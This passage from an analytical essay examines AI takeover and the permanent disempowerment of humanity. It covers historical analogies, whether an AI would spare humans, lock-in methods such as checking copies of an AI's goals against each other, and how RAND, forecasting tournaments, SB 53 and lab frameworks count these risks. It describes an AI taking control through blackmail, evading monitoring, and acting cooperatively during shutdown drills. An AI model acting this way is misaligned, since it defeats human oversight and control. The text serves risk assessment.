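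The rains failed in 1769, and a famine followed. Warren Hastings, who became the Company's governor in Bengal in 1772, estimated that at least a third of the population had died. Historians disagree about the number, and some put it much lower. Hastings also reported that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, because its collectors had kept up their demands by force.

Bengal's history supports the idea that an outsider can buy or persuade the people who use force. Indian soldiers made up most of the Company's army, and Bengal's taxes eventually paid for them. The nawabs also lost their powers in stages, through debts and treaties, and the Company acquired the most valuable right through a legal document. If Company rule was partly responsible for the famine deaths, they show that mass death can follow a transfer of control without any special weapon. A count of deaths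 from weapons would include deaths in the two battles but omit those from the famine.

But the case is no evidence that control can be gained without force. The battles came before the tax rights, and the Company could hardly have collected its debts without them. Mir Qasim recognised what was happening and resisted, and it took an army to stop him. Seventy years earlier, when the Mughal empire was much stronger, the Company had fought it and lost, then paid a fine and asked for pardon. The Company's trade was valuable then too, but that gave it little power over a state that could still beat it in battle.

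We should not infer any probability from this case, because somebody looking for a parallel to AI takeover will naturally choose a conquest by merchants over the many places where foreign merchants simply traded. The Company also had naval support and allies who expected to gain from its victory. An AI might have neither, or it might command loyal machines that no eighteenth-century merchant could have bought. Drought also helped cause the famine, so not all the deaths resulted from the change of ruler.

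### Whether a victorious AI would leave people alive

An AI that took control peacefully might still kill everyone later. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt gives three main reasons why people might die. Killing them might help the AI win or keep power. Its industry might expand until the Earth could no longer support human life. Or the AI might want to harm people or change them beyond recognition, which he thinks is less likely. He expects a takeover to kill around half of the people now living, but he thinks extinction is unlikely.

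He doubts extinction mainly because keeping people alive would take an AI so few resources. He estimates that it would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even a very weak preference for human survival could therefore be enough. The AI might not preserve much else, since it could put people in a shelter and boil the oceans. A weak preference also wouldn't protect people during the takeover itself, when sparing them might cause the AI to lose.

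Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, accepts that sparing Earth would take very little of an AI's resources, but denies that this gives the AI a reason to do it. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors and calculates that leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the energy it could collect. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. Rich people do give money away, but they give to causes they care about, so the disagreement is about whether an AI would care about people at all.

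Greenblatt thinks an AI would more likely than not have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might acquire some concern for humans in training. Others, such as aliens it met later, might also reward it for sparing them. He includes "acausal trade", in which agents that never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. A commenter on his post put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The commenter argued that only very successful alignment work could make an AI care about humans in the right way, and that such work would probably have prevented the takeover.

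Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the opposing case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in its online supplement. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a part of the supplement, argues against the hope that an AI would keep people because they produce something it values, such as art or truth. An AI powerful enough to rearrange the world would find a better source. Similarly, farmers who wanted eggs bred hens that laid faster and kept them in cramped conditions rather than giving them pleasant lives, and they would stop keeping hens if they could make eggs more cheaply without them.

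A slight concern for people might not save them either. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's other preferences would distort any small preference it had for human welfare. It might keep people but alter them to suit its tastes, as humans might remove parasites from nature. It might govern them forever by the moral standards of the 2020s. Or it might grant every wish, including someone's wish for the world to end. They offer these as illustrations, because they expect an AI would not care about people even this much.

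In several of those illustrations, people survive but are permanently disempowered. Yudkowsky and Soares say that confining humanity to a "terrarium" would itself be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, and Greenblatt expects a takeover to make the future much less good even if humans survive it. They disagree about how many people would die, but much less about whether the outcome belongs in an estimate of existential risk. An assessor who moved from one view to the other would change the non-lethal share of the risk but could keep the same total.

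People would also have some power to bargain, at least early on. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that humans run the power plants, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity. Bales adds that people could fight back with the AI systems they still controlled, or ally with some AI systems against others. Nuclear weapons, which are part of the risk budget, could keep people alive in this case. If people kept some that could survive a first strike, an AI might find it safer to leave humans the Earth and take the rest of the galaxy.

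The same power makes people dangerous to an AI. *But why would the AI kill us?* asks why an AI would leave behind "clever antagonists" who might build a rival system. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI is more likely to kill large numbers of people, because it would have more trouble winning without doing so, though it might also spare people to keep human allies. An AI loses a practical reason to keep people alive once robots can maintain the power supply, and a reason to kill them if it also becomes too strong for them to threaten. Their survival then depends mainly on what the AI wants and what else it could do with the Earth.

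If several AI systems were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down, one that stopped to protect people might lose a large part of its share to the others, even if protecting them would otherwise take few resources. An impatient AI might also refuse to wait a month. And an AI might never get around to protecting people if that were a very small priority. Greenblatt observes that human organisations seldom do well at tiny tasks that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work.

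Greenblatt's estimates cover only takeovers in which misaligned AI systems seize nearly all power. He excludes cases where they gain it through payment or trade and mostly keep their side of the deals. His figures therefore don't apply to gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems might never attack anyone but could outbid people for land, energy and food.

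## Establish whether the loss would be permanent

People who survive a transfer of control to AI might later take control back. The episode could then still be among the worst in history, but under most definitions it would not be an existential catastrophe. Loss of control can seem permanent and still end. British rule in Bengal ended in 1947, 182 years after the East India Company acquired the right to collect taxes there, but someone writing in 1900 might well have thought it would never end. Anyone who includes disempowerment in a total for existential risk therefore has to estimate both the chance that it happens and the chance that it is permanent.

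### What permanence requires

Under Sienicki and Sienicki's test, people must have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, not just left those means unused. Suppose an AI governs a country peacefully for 200 years and nobody objects. That history alone does not show whether the citizens have lost control or only delegated it. They have only delegated it if they could have voted to replace the AI at any time and the vote would have taken effect. They have lost it if the machines that run the ministries and the police would have ignored a vote, even if no vote was ever held.

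Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against inferring permanence from the passage of time. If people have not regained control by 2150, an assessor can report that, but to call the loss permanent, the assessor must explain why every route to regaining control would stay closed. A forecast needs less proof, since a risk budget contains probabilities, but it still needs reasons for thinking that those routes would close.

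### How an AI could keep control indefinitely

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could preserve a set of goals for an extremely long time. MacAskill summarises and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run outcome is much less uncertain than before. Lock-in therefore comes in degrees, and a society can keep changing in some ways after it has lost the ability to change in others.

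MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution for ever. It trains an AI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It gives the AI authority over automated police and soldiers, and stores copies of it in several places. As the working systems learn and change, the power can reload the original to check that they still have the same goals. It is as if judges could ask the framers of the American constitution what they had meant. A misaligned AI might use the same method to preserve its own goals.

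Copying an AI's goals helps preserve them because computers can compare the copies and repair any differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted each year. A single copy has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. With three copies, a computer can compare them every year and replace any that differs from the other two. The goals would then be lost only if two copies failed in the same year, which has a chance of about 3 in a million, so they have a 99.7 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. This assumes that the copies fail independently. Comparing them also can't detect a flaw in the original, because every copy would share it.

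East Germany's collapse in 1989 gives an idea of what else an AI government might avoid.

| What weakened East Germany's rulers | What might prevent it under AI rule |
|---|---|
| Their leader, Erich Honecker, was 77 and ill | AI systems do not age, and can run from copies |
| Security forces in Leipzig did not fire on a crowd of about 70,000, and guards in Berlin opened a border crossing without orders | Automated forces might have no one in them who could refuse |
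| Protesters had time to organise and grow in number | Surveillance could identify organisers early |
| Hungary let East Germans leave through its border, and the Soviet Union did not send troops to save the regime | There might be no outside power to offer an exit or withdraw support |

Human rulers also cannot choose what the next generation will believe. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose designers pick their preferences, and thinks people may eventually be able to pick their children's preferences too. A dictatorship would then need little surveillance, because its subjects would sincerely support it. This is a hard case for Sienicki and Sienicki's test, because the subjects might have a working vote and never want to use it. If the ruler has chosen how the voters will think, it seems reasonable to deny that the vote is a realistic means of restoration, but an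 assessor has to decide this explicitly.

An AI could be safe from outside rivals if it ruled the whole world, or if attack had become much harder than defence. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that a defensive advantage could last if there were no important technologies left to invent, and that the distances between stars might make star systems especially easy to defend.

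The point of no return could come well before anyone had the technology to rule for ever. MacAskill describes a government that can expect to stay in power for only 10 years, but uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

MacAskill is mostly describing people who use obedient AI to keep power, so his argument supports a permanent human dictatorship at least as well as permanent AI rule. It also relies on technology that does not exist. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century may be the most important in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he named lock-in as a weak point of that argument and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That paper explains much of how lock-in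 could work. But nobody has run an institution of this kind for even ten years, so the claim that one could last for millions of years rests only on engineering principles.

### Why control might return

One objection to permanence is that no government has yet lasted for ever, and most have lasted a few centuries at best. MacAskill answers that a long period of change does not prove that change will continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. That is true, but it gives no reason to think civilisation is about to settle. Kulveit and colleagues answer more specifically that abusive systems of the past relied on people, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI did the work, a system could keep running even if it failed its people completely.

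AI systems might also change or turn against each other. If an AI escaped its makers' control, that would be evidence that it is hard to give an AI lasting goals, and the AI would face the same difficulty whenever it built a more capable successor. If it refused to build one, a rival that took the risk might overtake it. This is a good reason to doubt that any one AI would rule forever, unless it first solved the alignment problem that its makers had failed to solve.

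However, people do not necessarily regain control when their rulers lose it. In 1858 the British Crown took over India from the East India Company, and Bengal's people remained subjects for another 89 years. AI systems could likewise replace each other for thousands of years while humans stayed powerless. Gradual disempowerment would probably look more like this succession of rulers than like MacAskill's constitution, since it involves many competing systems and nobody trying to preserve anything. The historical record of fallen regimes is therefore weaker evidence for human recovery than it first seems.

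A split among AI systems would help people most if one side needed them. In November 1775 Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, was short of soldiers, so he offered freedom to people enslaved by rebels if they would fight for Britain. Rival AI systems might promise people rights in return for land, votes or control of a power station. In an economy like the one Restrepo models, where human work becomes a tiny share of the total, people would have less and less to offer, so their best chance of finding an ally would come early.

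Engineers can test whether a file survives copying, and governments can test how well they manage without AI for a week. But no test lasting a few years can show that a system would hold power for a million years. Such tests also can't justify confidence that people would recover.

### The arithmetic of recovery

Suppose people have the same chance *r* of regaining control in every year. The chance that they still lack it after *T* years is

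(1 − r)^T

| Yearly chance of recovery | Still without control after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Less than 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If people have a constant yearly chance *r* of regaining control, and *r* is above zero, they will eventually regain it as long as they survive. At 1 per cent a year, this would take 100 years on average, which would be terrible for several generations but short compared with the hundreds of millions of years for which the Earth may stay habitable. Assuming a constant rate above zero therefore rules out permanent disempowerment, so anyone who argues for permanence has to argue that the yearly chance falls towards zero.

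MacAskill's escape velocity is an argument of this kind, and invented numbers show what it needs. Say the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first 10 years, 5 per cent in the next 20, 2.5 per cent in the next 40, and so on, with the risk halving each time the period doubles. The chance that it never falls is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81 per cent

If the risk stayed at 10 per cent for each period, the regime would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting through ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but it would eventually fall. Rulers who secure longer and longer terms therefore have a chance of permanent rule only if each term is also safer than the last, and the risks shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite.

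Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that people's chance of regaining control is 2 per cent each year or zero. The average is 1 per cent, which corresponds in the table to a 37 per cent chance of still lacking control after a century. The correct figure is 57 per cent, and it never drops below 50 per cent however long people wait. If a century does pass without recovery, the assessor should raise the probability that recovery is impossible from 50 per cent to about 88 per cent. Failure to recover is evidence of permanence, but its strength depends on what the assessor believed at the start.

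Assuming a constant yearly chance of recovery can also make recovery look too unlikely. People who live comfortably under AI rule might make no attempt to end it for 50 years, and then, once services began to fail, have a 5 per cent chance of regaining control each year. The chance that they would still not have regained control after a century is about 8 per cent, compared with 37 per cent at a steady 1 per cent a year.

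A temporary loss of control could become permanent if people die out before they reverse it. If they have a 1 per cent chance each year of regaining control and a 0.5 per cent chance of dying out, extinction comes first in about a third of cases. People might also regain control too late to get everything back. If AI systems had already settled the nearby stars and could defend them easily, humans who retook the Earth would regain only a small part of what they had lost.

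Given these difficulties, an estimate for the first century after a takeover is easier to defend than one for all time. Assessors should separately state the probability that the yearly chance of recovery falls to zero after that, and give their reasons.

### Sudden and gradual loss

The speed of the loss affects how many chances people get to stop it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI, that ends humanity or permanently reduces its potential. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from many smaller disruptions, each of which weakens society's ability to absorb the next, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

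In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, a cyberattack triggers the catastrophe by cutting the power on three continents. Markets crash, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, can proceed while society keeps functioning and need not end in a collapse. An accumulative catastrophe could also kill a great many people, so it doesn't belong wholly in the non-lethal share.

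Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but economies and supply chains recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be irreversible. A collapse might even restore human control if it destroyed the data centres that AI runs on.

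Gradual loss seems to leave more time for correction than a sudden takeover, which might give people a few days, but the extra time helps less if they are unlikely to act for most of it. If a handover took 30 years and people had a 5 per cent chance of reversing it each year, they would succeed in 79 per cent of cases. If nothing alarming happened during the first 25 years, and they had that yearly chance only in the last five, they would succeed in 23 per cent of cases.

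The philosopher Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to explain why warning signs might appear late, in a commentary on an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne about how humanity might survive powerful AI. Before the financial crisis, banks held smaller and smaller reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were few failures to prompt stricter rules until the whole system was close to its limit. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about armed forces, where people might notice a loss of control only after they had given up their authority.

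Vredenburgh adds that caution can fail even when people know about the general danger. A rule against taking serious risks will seldom block one more AI system, because each adds very little risk and may bring a large benefit. The rule might forbid the whole series of decisions, but it does not specify whether to judge them one at a time or together.

Time is also less useful if people lose skills as they wait. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that no institution would choose to do it while AI remained available. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which skills return much more slowly than they disappear, so that after a decade of delegation, a society would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. That seems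 too pessimistic for work that people can learn from books and recordings, since every generation starts with no skills and acquires them within a few decades. A slower recovery is still plausible where experts pass on their knowledge mainly by working with trainees.

If the AI were only slightly stronger than its opponents, people might be more likely to regain control in the first month after a sudden takeover than after 30 years of gradually losing it. They would know that a takeover had happened, and the country would still have many engineers, officials and soldiers who had been doing their jobs the week before. Against an overwhelmingly strong AI, those people would make little difference.

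### Signs that people could still take control back

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI development. (Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who defends AI successors.) He rates four as reversible, such as the influence of AI companies, and six as difficult to reverse, such as society's dependence on AI. He rates the other five as almost impossible to reverse. These include continued progress in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it.

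That last rating reflects how easily a finished model can be stored and run. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so one government could never prove to another that it had deleted every copy. These ratings are Barnett's judgments about the power to stop further development. A country that had lost that power might still govern the AI systems it used.

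Other signs concern everyday institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much those systems spend without supervision, and how complicated legislation has become. These figures could show a trend, but nobody knows what level would mark the point of no return. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills" in which people work without AI, because they have no reason to stay in practice if the system never fails. A drill provides better evidence than a trend because it tests whether a means of recovery works.

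*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that formal complaints procedures can make matters worse if institutions use them to look accountable while delegating more decisions to AI. An assessor should therefore count the decisions that objectors overturn, as Kingsland's residents did.

| Sign that restoration is still possible | How to check it |
|---|---|
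| Agencies and firms can work without a particular AI system | Switch it off for a week and record what stops |
| People can still learn the work | Count trainees who reach the required standard without AI |
| Objections change decisions | Count reversals, including reversals of decisions that AI recommended |
| People can refuse to enforce an order | Find out which police, military and power systems would stop if their staff walked out |
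| Governments know where the computing power is | Compare chip sales with the chips that inspectors find |
| Critics have their own information | Check whether auditors, courts and newspapers rely on the same AI models as the government |

Governments would have to repeat these checks, because a city that managed without AI for a week in 2027 might not be able to in 2032. A misaligned system might also recognise that a shutdown was a drill and cooperate because it would soon be switched on again. The checks are therefore better at measuring how much people depend on AI than at predicting whether it would resist a real shutdown.

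## Find what weapon-based and death-based assessments leave out

Two estimates of "AI risk" can cover different events, and the difference is usually in their definitions. An assessor who accepts that people could permanently lose control without mass killing therefore still has to check whether a published estimate includes that outcome.

### Splitting the total in two

Sienicki and Sienicki provide a simple way to do the accounting. Let E be the event that humanity reaches any of their three existential endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to bring about. Every future that contains E either contains C as well or does not, so

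P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The part with the catastrophe is

P(E and C) = P(C) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three endpoints if the catastrophe happens. Both equations follow from the ordinary rules of probability. They hold however the events are connected, but they give no reason to think any of them likely.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without any such catastrophe, in which case it belongs in P(E and not C). Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an assessor can omit this term only by explicitly assuming that it is zero. That assumption may be justified. Grilo would presumably put the term close to zero, because he thinks essentially every pathway goes through a more concrete threat. But he would need to argue for that estimate, which an author who never mentions the term has not done.

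The equation separates futures with a catastrophe from futures without one, regardless of whether anybody uses a weapon. A famine that killed billions would belong in the first group, so a weapon-based budget can miss some of the first group and all of the second.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures (all numbers here are invented). In 20 of them, AI causes a sudden catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. People recover in 12 of those 20. The other eight end in an existential outcome, five because of an engineered virus or a nuclear war and three because the food supply fails. Nobody survives in three of the eight. Of the 980 futures without a catastrophe, 12 end in permanent disempowerment, two after a sudden takeover and ten through gradual delegation. P(C) is then 2 per cent and Q is 60 per cent. The probability of a future with both a catastrophe and an existential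 outcome is 0.8 per cent, the probability of one with an existential outcome but no catastrophe is 1.2 per cent, and the total is 2 per cent.

| What an assessor counts | Futures out of 1,000 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All existential outcomes | 20 | 2% |
| Existential outcomes caused by a virus or nuclear war | 5 | 0.5% |
| Extinction | 3 | 0.3% |
| Existential outcomes that begin with a single incident | 10 | 1% |
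| Catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity | 20 | 2% |

The top and bottom rows have the same probability but share only eight futures. A 2 per cent forecast of AI catastrophe would include 12 disasters from which people recovered and omit 12 permanent losses of control, though an assessor who saw it might think it covered all the existential risk.

### How to audit an assessment

The term P(E and not C) usually drops out through one of three filters. Assessors may count only listed weapons or hazards, only deaths, or only single incidents. One can find out which filters an assessment uses by checking whether it would count two imaginary cases:

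- **Slow case.** Over 30 years, governments and companies hand their decisions to AI. Nobody dies as a result, most people become richer, and by the end they have no way to reverse the change.
- **Sudden case.** Within a week, AI systems take command of the major governments through blackmail and threats. Nobody dies, and people never regain control.

A list of weapons or a death threshold would normally exclude both a bloodless takeover and the slow case. A rule about single incidents, used alone, would exclude the slow case but could still include a bloodless takeover.

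The assessor should also check what period each estimate covers and what it assumes has already happened. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against directly combining estimates that have different time horizons, endpoints or conditioning events. For example, the assessor can't simply add a chance of extinction by 2100 to a chance of disempowerment that assumes someone has already built superintelligence.

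### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, counts only deaths, and only from the hazards it lists. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer explains that the team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society would not count. The researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, but not whether it would try, so their findings don't give an assessor a probability to enter in a risk budget.

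They examined three technologies:

| Technology | Could AI use it to cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | They found no plausible way | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland |
| Pathogens | They could not rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
| Geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate | The method could cause extinction, but AI's role was unclear | Someone would have to make a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases without being stopped |

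The team found extinction difficult to cause because a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's admission that geoengineering was "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team also noted that an attacker might combine methods, such as releasing a pathogen and then using nuclear weapons against the surviving towns.

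According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them. Permanent disempowerment of a living population has different requirements:

| What RAND says extinction requires | Would permanent disempowerment require it? |
|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | No, and gradual disempowerment requires no hostile objective at all |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants | Not those systems, though a takeover would probably need some automated police or soldiers |
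| The ability to persuade people to help and to avoid detection | Probably, at least until people can no longer take control back |
| The ability to keep running without people | Not while people are still willing to maintain the machines |

Of the requirements, persuasion carries over most directly to disempowerment without mass killing. RAND's team considered it as a way to recruit helpers and hide preparations for killing everyone, but not as a way for an AI to gain authority and then have no need to kill anyone. RAND's findings about warheads, viruses and greenhouse gases therefore tell an assessor little about that route.

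The comparison doesn't show that disempowerment is more likely than extinction. To keep people disempowered, the AI systems would have to stay in control while billions of people remained alive and might resist, which is a demanding requirement. An AI that caused extinction would not have this problem.

RAND's conclusion that killing everyone is hard lowers estimates of extinction risk more than estimates of total existential risk. An attack that left a million survivors would not cause extinction, but it would still be an existential catastrophe if they had no chance to rebuild under their own control.

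### A reply about the order of events

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), by the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND left out the most important step, which is an AI taking control. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, as Germany did when it bombed Rotterdam. The Observatory thinks an AI could similarly take control first, perhaps using propaganda and hired workers, and then cause extinction by any method and over any period.

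This weakens some of RAND's reasoning. In that reasoning, the main obstacle to killing everyone with a pathogen was that some communities would isolate themselves. An AI that already governed those communities could find them, control their supplies and wait for them to come out. RAND's finding that extinction is very difficult applies best to an AI facing governments that still work.

The Observatory also questions why an advanced AI would use only the three technologies that RAND chose. That is a fair objection to any claim that AI could not kill everyone, but it comes with no estimate of how likely an unlisted method is to work. One reader of the post asked for a concrete example. The Observatory accepts that the disagreement depends on whether one finds a given scenario plausible, and that calculations can do little to settle it.

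Another reader replied that RAND had deliberately limited its scope to extinction, so raising loss of control unfairly changed the question. The reader is right about RAND's scope. The Observatory's argument also ends in extinction, because it treats loss of control mainly as a step that makes killing everyone easier. An assessor who accepted the whole criticism might raise their estimate of extinction risk, but would still have no estimate for a future in which AI permanently rules a large and healthy population.

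### Death thresholds in a forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used death thresholds when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The 169 participants included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events in the near future. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that a catastrophe meant more than 10 per cent of humans dying within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

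| Forecast for 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear war, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |

Whether AI or nuclear weapons look like the greater risk depends on the threshold. Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Neither question covered permanent disempowerment. The gap between AI and nuclear weapons might be much larger for that outcome, since there are few ways a nuclear war could leave most people alive but permanently without influence.

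A forecast of existential risk from AI need not fall between the extinction and catastrophe columns. The tournament counts an event as a catastrophe only if a tenth of humanity dies, so the catastrophe forecast doesn't include the probability that AI takes permanent control and nobody dies. Total existential risk from AI could therefore be higher than 2.13 per cent even for someone who agreed with the superforecasters about deaths.

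Hadshar's summary lists the 0.38 per cent forecast of extinction next to Ord's 10 per cent for AI, which is about 26 times as large. A footnote explains that Ord's definition is strictly broader and runs to 2120. Some of the gap comes from disagreement about AI and some from the definitions, but we can't tell how much comes from each using the two numbers alone.

The participants' reasons also need reassessing before anyone applies them to disempowerment. Some teams thought extinction unlikely because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. This suggests that some people would survive, but not that they would be in charge. Teams also suggested that AI might seek resources in space rather than on Earth. That should lower a forecast of deaths, but it closely resembles Bales's example of disenfranchisement. A forecaster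 persuaded by this argument might reasonably lower their estimate of the chance of extinction and raise their estimate of the chance that humanity permanently loses its influence.

### Single incidents in California law

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) limits these to foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human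 oversight, or evading its developer's control.

Loss of control is on the list, but it counts only when it might lead to that much harm. A developer would have to consider the risk that a model might escape and steal $1 billion at once. If the model escaped and earned $1 billion by selling useful services, it would not have damaged or taken anybody's property, although the money could give it the same power. The definition also excludes harm from lawful federal government activity, which could include harm from an agency that legally handed its decisions to AI.

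An earlier draft was stricter about deaths but more flexible about time. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If an AI stole $5 million from each of 300 companies over a year, the $1.5 billion total could easily have met the draft's definition as a scheme. Under the enacted law, lawyers would have to argue about whether the 300 thefts were one incident.

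Even the draft would not have covered the slow case. It would have let regulators add up harms over time, but only deaths, injuries and financial losses, and people in the slow case become richer.

### Control and persuasion in company frameworks

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists loss of control and harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers should assess, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

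OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the Code and SB 53. Its definition of systemic risk includes severe harms with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but the word "including" means other harms can also count. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and defines three tiers of ability to escape oversight. A model in the top tier can hide from monitoring and acquire resources while people actively try to stop it. Those abilities are much of what an AI would need for a takeover, with or without deaths, although OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

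Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit in, because OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to direct, modify or shut down *a model*. Every model in an economy might obey its operator and stop when told to, yet stopping them might do too much harm for any company or government to give the order. Each developer could then truthfully report that its own models were under control. Assessing one model at a time can therefore miss a cumulative change, much as assessing one incident at a time can.

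OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework* tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reason entirely unconvincing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would handle persuasion in other ways, such as rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

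The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to distort public opinion. But OpenAI has not set any tiers for it and describes its approach as exploratory. OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. This makes sense for influence campaigns, since a test of one conversation can't reveal thousands of coordinated accounts. Monitoring would be less useful if people already depended on a system by the time monitors recognised the problem.

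Google DeepMind, by contrast, has expanded its safety framework to cover more risks. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new warning level for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, if this could reasonably result in additional harm "at severe scale". DeepMind also extended the framework to misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down, and to large internal deployments. In April 2026 it added lower warning levels in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner.

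DeepMind's manipulation level is about misuse, so it does not necessarily cover the voluntary dependence that Sharma and colleagues found among some Claude users. A transfer of authority that people were persuaded to accept would count only if DeepMind regarded the transfer itself as severe harm.

| Assessment | Slow case, without deaths | Sudden case, without deaths |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's extinction study | No | No |
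| The 2022 forecasting tournament | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | Only if one incident might also cause the required injuries or property loss |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Perhaps in part, as harmful manipulation | Probably, as loss of control |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Perhaps in part, if people misuse a model to manipulate others | Probably, as interference with shutdown |

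### The case for counting narrow outcomes

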